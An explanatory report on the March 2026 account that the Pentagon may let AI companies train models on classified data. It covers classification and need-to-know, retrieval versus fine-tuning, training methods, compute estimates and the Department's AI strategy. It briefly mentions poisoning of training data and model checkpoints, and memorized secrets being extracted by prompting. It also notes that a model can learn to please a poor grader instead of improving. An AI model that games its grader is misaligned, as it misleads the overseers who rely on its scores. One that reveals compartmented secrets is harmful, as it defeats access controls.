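# The Pentagon's plan to let AI companies train models on classified military data

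## What was reported in March 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Since September 2025, the Trump administration has called the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, the Department of War. The department runs large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on networks that hold classified data, which is information the US government restricts by statute and executive order. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the department was also discussing secure facilities where companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes Grok, would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, as far as the public knows, models on these networks could process secret documents and answer questions about them but were not trained on them.

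### The report and its sources

James O'Donnell's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* (2026) appeared on 17 March. Its main source is a US defense official who spoke on background, meaning O'Donnell could use the information but not the official's name. The official made the central claim and said the Department would first test how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery. Two other people familiar with such operations described the setting as a data center with accreditation (official approval to hold data at a given classification level), where a copy of a model is paired with the classified data. They know how such facilities work, but that doesn't mean they know about this plan. The Department did not comment, so the report's only source for the plan's existence is one unnamed official.

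A summary on the AI news site The Decoder, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, adds that the Department would keep ownership of the data and that company staff would see any of it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The summary names OpenAI and xAI as likely participants, but neither company has a publicly known contract for this work.

O'Donnell's headline says the Pentagon is "planning", but the text says it is "discussing plans". The difference matters because officials discuss many plans that they never carry out. Outlets that retold the story tended to keep the stronger word. The Decoder has "plans" in its headline and "discussing" further down, while Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the Department is "making plans", but adds "If true". The retellings are also unclear about who would do the training.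 The Decoder says the companies would, while Engadget says the companies in one sentence and the Pentagon in another.

Official documents published since then are consistent with the report but do not confirm it. In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers deployment and does not mention training on classified data. In June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump allowed agencies to use customized models where a commercial product does not suit the mission, and ordered a roadmap that should include high-security AI computing facilities. Such facilities could be used to train models, but they could equally be used to run finished ones. The memorandum does not mention training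 on classified data either, though it provides for a classified annex.

The phrase "military-tuned" does not show that a model was trained on classified data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) used such terms in September to describe new models on GenAI.mil, a Department platform for unclassified work.

### Why it was news

Keeping models from learning secrets had been a deliberate safeguard. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that Microsoft had spent 18 months building a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on an "air-gapped" cloud, meaning one not connected to the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. The model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this kept it "clean".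 The worry was that a model might absorb secrets from one user's questions and later reveal them. Training on classified data would deliberately give up that protection, at least for the copies of the model trained this way.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reached classified networks by a similar route. According to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services made this possible, since those two firms ran the secure platforms and cloud services that host the model. By early 2026 Claude was in use for work as sensitive as analyzing targets in Iran, and it was still only answering questions. (The Department has since broken with Anthropic over limits on military use. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil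 Michael, told Vincent and other reporters.)

Claude Gov, a family of Claude models for national security customers, is an example of a company altering models for classified work without, as far as anyone has reported, training them on classified data. Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, and a person familiar with them told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to provide custom models to national security customers.

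Only some details of how Anthropic customized Claude for this work are public. Its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, credits feedback from government customers and lists the improvements: the models refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and handle important languages and cybersecurity data better. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the government, describes the product as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, so Anthropic did train Claude for classified work. But it has not said that the training data included classified material, and none of the listed improvements would require that. A developer can teach a model to accept documents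 with classification markings by showing it invented ones, and can improve its Persian or Korean with public text. Because Anthropic has not published the training data, one can say only that there is no known case of it training Claude on classified material.

The Decoder, following O'Donnell, describes the report as the first known indication that makers of language models might train directly on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered older computer vision models, which recognize objects in images, and commercially available data.

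### Who may see what

US officials classify information at one of three main levels, according to the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause: confidential (damage to national security), secret (serious damage) and top secret (exceptionally grave damage). To see classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level and must also need the information for their job, a requirement known as need-to-know. Agencies keep the most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

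Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for AI systems, gave German an example. An analyst who works on Iraq has no reason to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, even though the analyst may be cleared for that classification level and the reports may be held in the same agency, perhaps on the same floor. The rule limits what any one careless or disloyal employee can give away.

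The Department sorts cloud services, meaning computing that it rents or shares instead of running on its own machines, into Impact Levels. The level depends on the type of information and the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The definitions of levels 2 to 6 below come from the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), published by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Department's information technology.

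| Impact Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information with no special controls |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but comes with handling rules |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, including unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
| IL7 | Information above secret, in common usage; the guide has no such level |

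The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into their neighbors, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The rules are much stricter at IL6, where only clouds reserved for the Department or the federal government qualify, and they must either stand alone or connect to secret networks.

IL7 is harder to define. The Department uses the term in its announcements, but the DISA guide covers information only up to secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. DISA removed an earlier edition's section on classified information above secret to avoid confusion, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy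 AI* (2026) also distinguishes it from IL6. The German broadcaster DW reported that both levels go no higher than secret. That is probably a mistake, since IL6 already covers everything up to secret, so IL7 would then be redundant.

An Impact Level applies to a system and does not include the need-to-know rule. Approval at IL6 means that the servers are fit to hold secret data. A separate decision determines which of the thousands of people with secret clearances should open a given file, and software ordinarily enforces that decision file by file. Much of the argument about training is about what happens to that control.

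### One intelligence report, used in three ways

Suppose an analyst has a one-page report, classified secret, in which a source in a shipyard says that a frigate will sail on 14 May with its radar out of order. The analyst's agency can use the report with a language model in three ways, which differ greatly in what they leave behind.

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, and it does not change the weights.

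The simplest option is to paste the report into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and ask when the frigate will sail. The model answers "14 May" because that date is in the prompt. The session doesn't change the model's weights, so a colleague who asks about the frigate in a new session will get no information from the report.

The software around the model may have kept much of the exchange. German points out that a commercial service may hold an uploaded document in a temporary cache, or the company that owns the service may use the document in later training. Operators of secure systems therefore often set them to delete questions and answers at the end of a session. On classified networks, the supplier may not see the exchange at all. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no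 visibility into its technology there once it is deployed. Chappell fears a model that learns from its users' questions, but this would happen only if somebody later trained it on the record of those questions.

An agency has millions of pages, too many to paste by hand. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, automates the pasting. Software first splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It stores the passages and their lists in a vector database. When the analyst asks about the frigate, the software turns the question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt with the question. As with pasting, the model works from the text in its prompt, and its weights do not change.

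After retrieval, too, the model retains nothing, and the report stays in the library. If the agency withdraws the report, the next search will not find it. For an analyst who covers Iraq, the software can search only the Iraq library, so a passage about a Chinese frigate never reaches the model. The software checks need-to-know before the model receives any text, but that check depends on the library's permissions being set correctly. The model also cannot use a passage that the search misses.

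The third course is to use the report for fine-tuning. O'Donnell's sources did not name a training method, as far as the published accounts show, but a copy of an existing model brought together with classified data suggests fine-tuning and not a new model built from nothing. Here the report serves as an exercise. The computer runs the model over the text, and at each token compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. The standard measure of error, the loss, is

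L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and p for the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose that after "the frigate will sail with its" the model gives "radar" a probability of one in a thousand. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability were one half, it would add only 0.7. The computer then works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss and shifts it a little that way:

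θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The procedure repeats over many documents, often several times over the same ones.

If the agency later deletes the report from the training computer, the model will still be changed. It is hard to say in general what the model retains. It may have learned only the format and vocabulary of such reports, which could be what the agency wanted. It may give the right date when someone asks about the frigate. Or it may have stored the wording closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorization. Whatever the model retains is spread over many weights and mixed with what it learned from other documents, so nobody can delete it like a file. The sure remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before the training.

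The trace also doesn't record who is allowed to see the information, and everyone who uses this version of the model uses the same weights. According to Engadget's account of O'Donnell's report, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Department shares one model, staff could receive information that their clearance does not cover. Mehta was less worried about a leak to the general public, because only the military would use these versions.

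An agency could combine the methods by fine-tuning a model on the style and terminology of intelligence reports while still fetching the facts from a library with access controls. It could also train a separate model for each compartment. The agency therefore has to decide which material to train into a model's weights, and for which users.

### What is in dispute

Three questions divide those who favor training on classified data from those who oppose it.

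German writes that the right prompting could extract the contents of any confidential file used in training. If this is true of every file, a model trained across compartments could reveal any of their files to a user who finds the right prompt. If only a small and predictable share of the training data can be extracted, careful selection of the data and limits on who uses the model might be enough protection.

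If a model can answer as well by looking documents up (retrieval) as it can after training on them, there is little reason to put secrets into its weights. The case for training depends on tasks where the useful knowledge is spread across too many documents for a search to gather into one prompt.

The Department would own the data, but the resulting model would start as a company's product, already trained on the company's choices about what to refuse. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's approval. How far that is possible depends on who holds the weights, who can retrain them, and what the contract permits.

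## How a model would be trained inside an accredited data center

O'Donnell's sources said the training would take place in an accredited data center but left out most of the procedure. The US government has run classified computers for decades, and its usual rules for them suggest much of the missing procedure.

| Step | Reported in March 2026 | Inferred from ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit the site | The work would take place in an accredited data center | The building and the computers need separate approvals |
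| Bring in the weights | A copy of the model goes in | Staff check the files on entry, and the copy does not come out again |
| Add the data | The copy is paired with classified data | The agencies that produced the documents decide which ones to release |
| Train | Companies would train military versions | The method, and who operates the machines |
| Test | The Department would first evaluate models trained on unclassified data | Another round of tests follows the classified training |
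| Deploy | The versions are for military use | They run only on networks approved for the level of the training data |

### Getting the model and the data into the building

A data center that handles the most restricted intelligence has to be a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which must meet standards for its walls, doors and alarms and, where needed, for blocking stray radio signals from the equipment. The computers need separate approval from an official, who reviews their security plan and test results, then accepts the remaining risk in writing. This can be slow, and the military services do it in different ways. In its summary of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee calls for one standard process for all of them.

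Commercial companies have met these requirements for more than a decade, so the Department would not need a new kind of building. Amazon says it launched its first air-gapped cloud for top secret work in 2014 and one for secret work in 2017. AWS, its cloud division, had the secret one accredited under the Department's cloud security guide.

The weights arrive as files. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Staff would scan the files for malicious code and compare their digital fingerprint with the one the company supplied. A match proves that nobody has altered the files since the company sealed them, but it can't reveal a fault that someone trained into the model earlier. S. 4656, a Senate bill published on GovInfo about AI supplied to the Department, covers this kind of attack,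 including the poisoning of training data and of "model checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights).

Choosing the documents is probably harder than moving the model. An agency that produces an intelligence report can forbid others to share it without permission, so a collection drawn from several agencies may need permission from each of them. If even one document in a thousand is top secret, the whole collection is top secret. Officials can also classify a collection higher than any document in it if the combination reveals something new. Technicians then have to turn scanned pages into text, remove duplicates and set some documents aside for testing.

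After training, the Department would want to test whether the model had improved at its military tasks and whether it had become worse at anything else, a common side effect of fine-tuning. Two provisions of the defense law for fiscal year 2026 are relevant to such tests, though neither was written for models trained on classified data. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to have testing standards for publicly available models hosted in classified environments, and secure places to evaluate them, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a summary in a database of AI laws. Section 1533 sets up a team to write assessment and oversight requirements for the Department's AI models, according to the advocacy group ARI.

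The trained model would run on networks that already carry commercial models. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reported that Amazon and Microsoft supply infrastructure for this under the agreements of May 2026. A model trained on secret documents could run on a secret or a top secret network, but one trained on top secret documents could run only on the top secret network, which has far fewer users.

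### The conditions the Department has stated

The Decoder reported that the Department would keep ownership of the data. That is easy to do, since the government controls classified information no matter who owns the disk it is on. Who would own the tuned weights is harder to settle. The commercial worry is that a supplier might use military data to improve the products it sells to everyone else. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would prohibit contractors from using Department data for commercial AI training, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. Keeping the trained copy inside the facility would also prevent much of this use. But engineers would still remember which mixture of data worked and which settings failed, and that knowledge is worth money to an AI company.

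How often company staff would need to see the data depends on the work. A training program can process millions of documents without anyone reading them, and an engineer can follow its progress on a graph of the loss, a measure of the model's errors. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers usually open the documents the program was processing at the time, which here would require a clearance. A cleared government employee could do this, but the people who know the model best work for the company, so the Department would need to have some of them cleared or accept slower repairs.

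The first trial, on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery, would be a sensible way to test whether the training is useful. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 commercial images of ports and tests it on 5,000 new ones. If the model counts ships no better than the untrained version, there is little reason to go on to classified images. If it does much better, outside experts can check the result, because anyone can buy the images.

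The Department would learn much less about security from the trial. Satellite companies sell their images to many customers, so a model that reveals one does no harm, and counting ships is a different task from drawing conclusions from thousands of written reports. To learn how much secret text a trained model reveals, the Department would need to train one on text, perhaps invented reports containing made-up secrets that testers would then try to extract. No public account mentions such a test.

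### Which kind of training

"Training" covers several methods, and the choice among them determines what data the facility needs and how many people must handle it.

Continued pretraining, the simplest method, trains the model on raw documents, as with the frigate report. Most of a model's original training works this way, so companies already have the software and experience. The method needs a great deal of text but almost no human labor for each document. It also pushes the model toward the wording of its sources more directly than the other methods do.

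In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from worked examples. Each pairs a request with a good answer: "Summarize these three reports on the shipyard", the reports, and the summary that an experienced analyst wrote. The loss is the same as before, except that the computer usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t in the answer. A few thousand good examples can change how a model writes and what it focuses on. For classified work, however, analysts with security clearances need time to write or select those examples.

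Reinforcement learning replaces the model answer with a score. The model produces several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one, and the computer makes the better-scoring answers more probable. In its simplest form it adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where r is the score for answer y to request x, and E is the average over requests and over the answers the model gives. This suits tasks with a result that someone can check. Intelligence work has some of these: the frigate either sailed on 14 May or it didn't, so an agency could score old predictions against what happened. Many judgments have no such answer key, and then a person, or another model, has to do the grading. A model can also learn to please a poor grader without getting better at the task.

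The fourth option, adapters, is a way of storing the change, and an agency can combine it with any of the other methods. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added numbers. In low-rank adaptation, the best-known version, the computer replaces a large table of weights W with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables. Take a W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The result is a small file that staff can attach to the original model or remove from it. An agency could keep one adapter for each compartment and load only the one that the user may see. That would restore some of the control that a single shared model loses, provided that the software loads the right file.

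A developer adapting a model for an intelligence agency might well use continued pretraining to teach it vocabulary and background, then supervised examples to teach it the form of the answers. Continued pretraining best fits the condition that company staff rarely see the data, because the other methods need people to write, choose or grade answers. Government analysts could do that work instead.

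### How large a facility

A rule of thumb gives the computing cost of training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Training an adapter takes only about four in total, because the computer doesn't calculate changes for the weights that stay fixed.

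Take a model of 70 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of text, which is about 15 million pages:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations

Nvidia's H100 chip, since surpassed by newer ones, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of that maximum. At that rate, 512 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the run takes 21,000 seconds, or roughly six hours.

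The same calculation gives very different results for other jobs. The example of training from scratch here is Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, because Meta published its size and the amount of text used to train it.

| Job | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on 512 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 billion | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 6 hours |
| A larger model, same text | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 3.4 days |
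| The same model, much more text | 70 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 24 days |
| Llama 3.1, from nothing | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |

Chips of this type usually come eight to a server, so 512 of them fill 64 servers, which would fit in one large room and draw less than a megawatt, including cooling. An accredited site could hold them and still be far smaller than the campuses where companies train new models. The minimum number of chips depends on memory. Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to hold the weights, the corrections and some running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.1 terabytes, or the memory of at least 14 H100s. On 16 chips the six-hour run would take about eight days, which an agency could accept.

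Frontier models are larger, and their makers mostly keep the sizes secret. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters in use, but memory still has to hold all of them. Developers rarely succeed on the first attempt. Twenty trial runs of the 70-billion-parameter example would occupy the 512 chips for five days, and twenty runs of the trillion-parameter example would occupy them for more than two months.

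Everyday use may well need more computing than training does. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the computing used in the six-hour training run could instead process 30 billion tokens of questions, documents and answers. If 10,000 analysts each put 100,000 tokens a day through the model, they would use that much in a month. This makes it difficult to tell from the outside what a classified data center is for, since one full of AI chips may never train a model.

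Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to fine-tuning. It could be for training a frontier model from scratch on a classified site, but nobody has reported a plan to do that.

### Why the trained weights become classified

The published accounts do not cover how the Department would classify the trained weights, but its ordinary rules leave little room to treat them as unclassified. Anyone who restates classified information in a new form must keep its classification. Weights are an unusual case because people can't read them like a page, but a model can memorize some of its training text. No known inspection can prove that a given set of weights contains none, so an official would have no basis for releasing them as unclassified. The rules also treat a drive that has been in a secret computer as secret until someone with authority decides otherwise.

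The trained copy must stay on approved machines, and only cleared people may handle it. The company can't take it to its laboratory to investigate a fault or build the next product on it. An adapter trained on secret documents would be just as secret, although ordinary commercial copies of the unaltered model beneath it would still exist.

This creates a problem whenever the company releases a newer model, which the leading companies do every few months. The new version comes from the commercial side, without the classified training. Staff can't copy the earlier changes across, because changes to one model's weights don't carry over to a model with a different design, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained with. They have to bring in the new weights, repeat the training, test the result and get it approved. They can reuse the prepared documents, worked examples and tests,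 which may stay useful longer than anything else the project produces.

Congress has been pushing for speed. A House subcommittee's May 2026 proposal, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, at several classification levels where appropriate. In that time, a finished commercial model needs only security checks and approval, while a model trained on classified data also needs the training itself and a longer set of tests. The computing might take hours or days, but people have to judge the results.

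If the Department can't keep up, its analysts will have to choose between an older model that knows their material and a newer one that reasons better. Emil Michael complained about a similar problem in September, when he told Vincent and other reporters that relying on Anthropic alone had been a mistake. He said the leading company changes from month to month, so the military could have been left with a model that had fallen behind. Using several suppliers reduces that risk, but each supplier's model would need its own classified training.

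### The precedent of Project Maven

Contractors have trained AI on military imagery before. In April 2017 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. People marked vehicles, buildings and other objects in the footage, and contractors used the marked frames to train computer vision models to find such objects in new video. The military tried the models in the field, and the developers retrained them on what the models had got wrong.

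Google was Project Maven's best-known contractor until 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Google said then that its software was for recognizing objects in unclassified data, so its work is a weaker precedent for training on classified data than the project's reputation suggests. Still, Maven shows that the Department can work with private companies for years on repeated labeling, training and field testing.

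A vision model of that kind can also reveal less about its training data. It takes an image and returns boxes with labels from a fixed list, such as "truck, 93%". A user can infer some of what was in the data from what the model recognizes, since a model that identifies a rare missile launcher must have been trained on pictures of one or something similar. But the user can't ask it where the launcher was or who took the picture. A language model can answer in any words it has learned, which makes it more useful to an analyst but makes its output much harder to restrict.

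Maven now includes language models. Its users work with Palantir's Maven Smart System software, and Michael told Vincent and other reporters that these users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. His comments were about using the models, so we can't infer from them whether anyone has trained the models on Maven's data.

### The state of the plan in December 2026

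As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 nobody had announced a facility for training language models on the Department's classified data, a contract or budget line to pay for one, or a training run. There are several signs of preparation, but each has another possible explanation.

The closest match is a plan that CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI computing, announced on 30 July with the defense contractor Leidos. The two companies intend to offer the Department and the intelligence agencies secure environments for "model training, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment, and continuous monitoring" in data centers accredited as SCIFs, which is very nearly the setting O'Donnell's sources described. The announcement shows that the companies expect demand, but it lists "features envisioned", names no government contract, and makes the computing depend on mission needs and congressional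 funding.

Amazon is selling something similar to defense contractors. At its Washington conference around the start of July, it presented a secret-level cloud where contractors can run their own classified work. Northrop Grumman is the cloud's first user. Amazon listed training models on "sensitive operational information" as one use. It also described a cloud for the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, the first with enterprise-wide authorization to process secret nuclear data. That cloud will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program. The agency is part of the Energy Department, so its cloud is not part of the Pentagon's plan, and Amazon did not mention training a language model there.

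Contract documents relate more directly to the AI companies, though the government has blacked out much of the text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages about agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. All four agreements provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses that include intelligence analysis, and allow the Department to share "benchmarks datasets" with the companies. A benchmark is a test, and a company can use the results to improve a model without training it on the test data.

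OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026, which allowed the use of its models on classified networks, has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The government redacted everything under that heading, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An earlier version, which OpenAI and the Department both call a draft, described mission models as designed for national security uses. "Refinement" could equally mean fine-tuning on classified data or on invented examples, as may have happened with Claude Gov. The February agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands, but their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system.

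The proposals in Congress concern computers and networks more than training. The House Armed Services Committee text would require a plan for modernizing top secret networks, including an assessment of AI's computing needs. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a plan for private data centers on military bases and a study of commercial software on classified networks. Representative Pat Harrigan went further in June with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have the Department assess the value of its own centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. Such a project would be a much larger undertaking than fine-tuning a company's model.

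Harrigan proposed to put this in the research part of the defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, has no section under the proposal's heading there. The research part includes a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" and a pilot program on data security for AI systems, but no section heading in it or in the procurement part refers to training models on classified data. This is weak evidence that the proposal was left out, because the House subcommittee had put its main AI proposals under cyberspace, and Congress can fund secret programs through classified annexes. The subcommittee's own plan for top secret networks would have gone to Congress in classified form, with an unclassified summary only if the Department chose to write one.

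## The Department's case: an "AI-first" military needs models that know its data

No official is known to have argued publicly for training language models on classified data. But officials have often argued for making more use of the military's data, and the case for the plan starts there. Its main text is a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, two months before O'Donnell's report. In it, Hegseth directed the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

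### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth gave each military service and agency 30 days to send the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Department's AI work, a current catalog of its data at all classification levels. He gave the under secretary for intelligence the same deadline to set up "exploitation pathways" for intelligence data. The AI office may now order the release of any Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses one of its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, who can settle the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary.

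Three days later, Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he called data hoarding a national security risk and said the deputy secretary could dismiss staff or withhold money where the obstruction continued.

In the memo, Hegseth also said he wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as people intend. A House subcommittee proposed the same 30-day goal months later.

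He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The processes he wants to speed up include data sharing, security approvals and testing. Most classification rules rest on a president's executive order, which a board inside the Department can't set aside, so the need-to-know rule still stands. But the owner of a file now has less time and less freedom to refuse a request for it.

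Contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, a term that later led to the break with Anthropic.

Hegseth also named seven projects to set the pace. Each has a single leader who reports progress every month, and each had six months to give a first demonstration.

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
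| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation of combat, using AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence by "dynamic pressure", which the memo does not explain further |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for all three million personnel, at all classification levels |
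| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build AI agents for office work |

### Whether the memo provides for training

Hegseth doesn't mention training a model on classified data anywhere in the memo. He comes closest when he writes that the data advantage is meaningless if "our developers and operators cannot exploit it". Developers could do that by training a model on the data, but "exploit" could also mean searching the data, running statistics on it or giving it to a model through retrieval. He also wanted technical standards for new secure data centers, which could be used for training models or just for running them. The memo has a classified annex, which may contain more.

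In the Texas speech he went slightly further, complaining that too much data was stuck in separate databases where "operators, engineers and industry" could not see it. Companies would need access to military data to train models on it.

Training a model requires documents from many offices, each of which may have reasons to refuse. Hegseth's orders make refusal harder, so training is a natural next step. The orders would be just as useful for building a better search system, which also requires knowing what data exists and how to reach it.

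The Department has kept working on access since then. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Department announced a pilot program in October that will use AI to manage classification. The accompanying memo describes the outdated procedures as "endangering" to its mission. The program could matter for training because a single file that should have been downgraded from top secret years ago can keep a whole collection, and any model trained on it, off the secret network.

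### The argument from data

The Department first argues that commercial AI won't give the United States a lasting lead. Hegseth said in Texas that rivals can read American research, copy inventions and distill American models by training their own on those models' answers. The memo still counts computing and "model innovation" among America's advantages, but the argument depends only on rivals being able to catch up with whatever model the Pentagon buys.

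He added that they can't easily copy the data from two decades of American military and intelligence operations. That is true, but some of this data is worth much more than the rest. US forces spent much of those years fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and video of pickup trucks will not teach a model much about Chinese destroyers. Years of intelligence on the Chinese navy would be far more useful, but the agencies guard that data most closely.

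Hegseth did not spell out the last step of the argument, which is that some tasks depend on a model having learned from this data. The Decoder gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of what the models might learn from. Two kinds of task best support the argument, and the first is noticing a small clue in a picture.

Suppose satellites have photographed a naval pier 400 times. In 40 cases a frigate left within three days, and 30 of those 40 pictures show a certain kind of covered truck on the pier. The truck also appears in 18 of the other 360 pictures. The chance that a frigate is about to leave, given that the truck is there, is

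P(departure | truck) = 30 / (30 + 18) = 0.625

Without the clue, the chance is 40 in 400, or 10%. A commercial model may well spot the truck in a new picture. But its training data wouldn't show that the truck raises the chance of a departure from 10% to about 63%, because that fact is only in the archive and perhaps in the memory of an analyst who has watched the pier for years.

Once an analyst has noticed this pattern, however, they can describe it to any model in one sentence of the prompt. Training is more useful when an archive holds thousands of faint clues that nobody has written down. An experienced analyst, for instance, may be unable to explain why a picture looks wrong.

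The other task is connecting new reports with old ones. Suppose a source mentions that a welder at a naval shipyard complains that a pump is too quiet to check by ear. Four years earlier, another agency had reported that the same navy was buying parts for a new submarine cooling system. The two reports share few words, so a search based on one could easily miss the other. Someone who had read everything about that navy might connect them at once. Supporters of training hope that a model could do the same across far more files than a person can read.

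A shortage of analysts makes this more attractive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2022, the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The Department collects far more than Maxar does.

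Officials also present AI as a race they can't leave. In September, the Department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This argument supports adopting AI quickly, but it supports training on classified data only if that training makes the models better.

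### What GenAI.mil's growth shows

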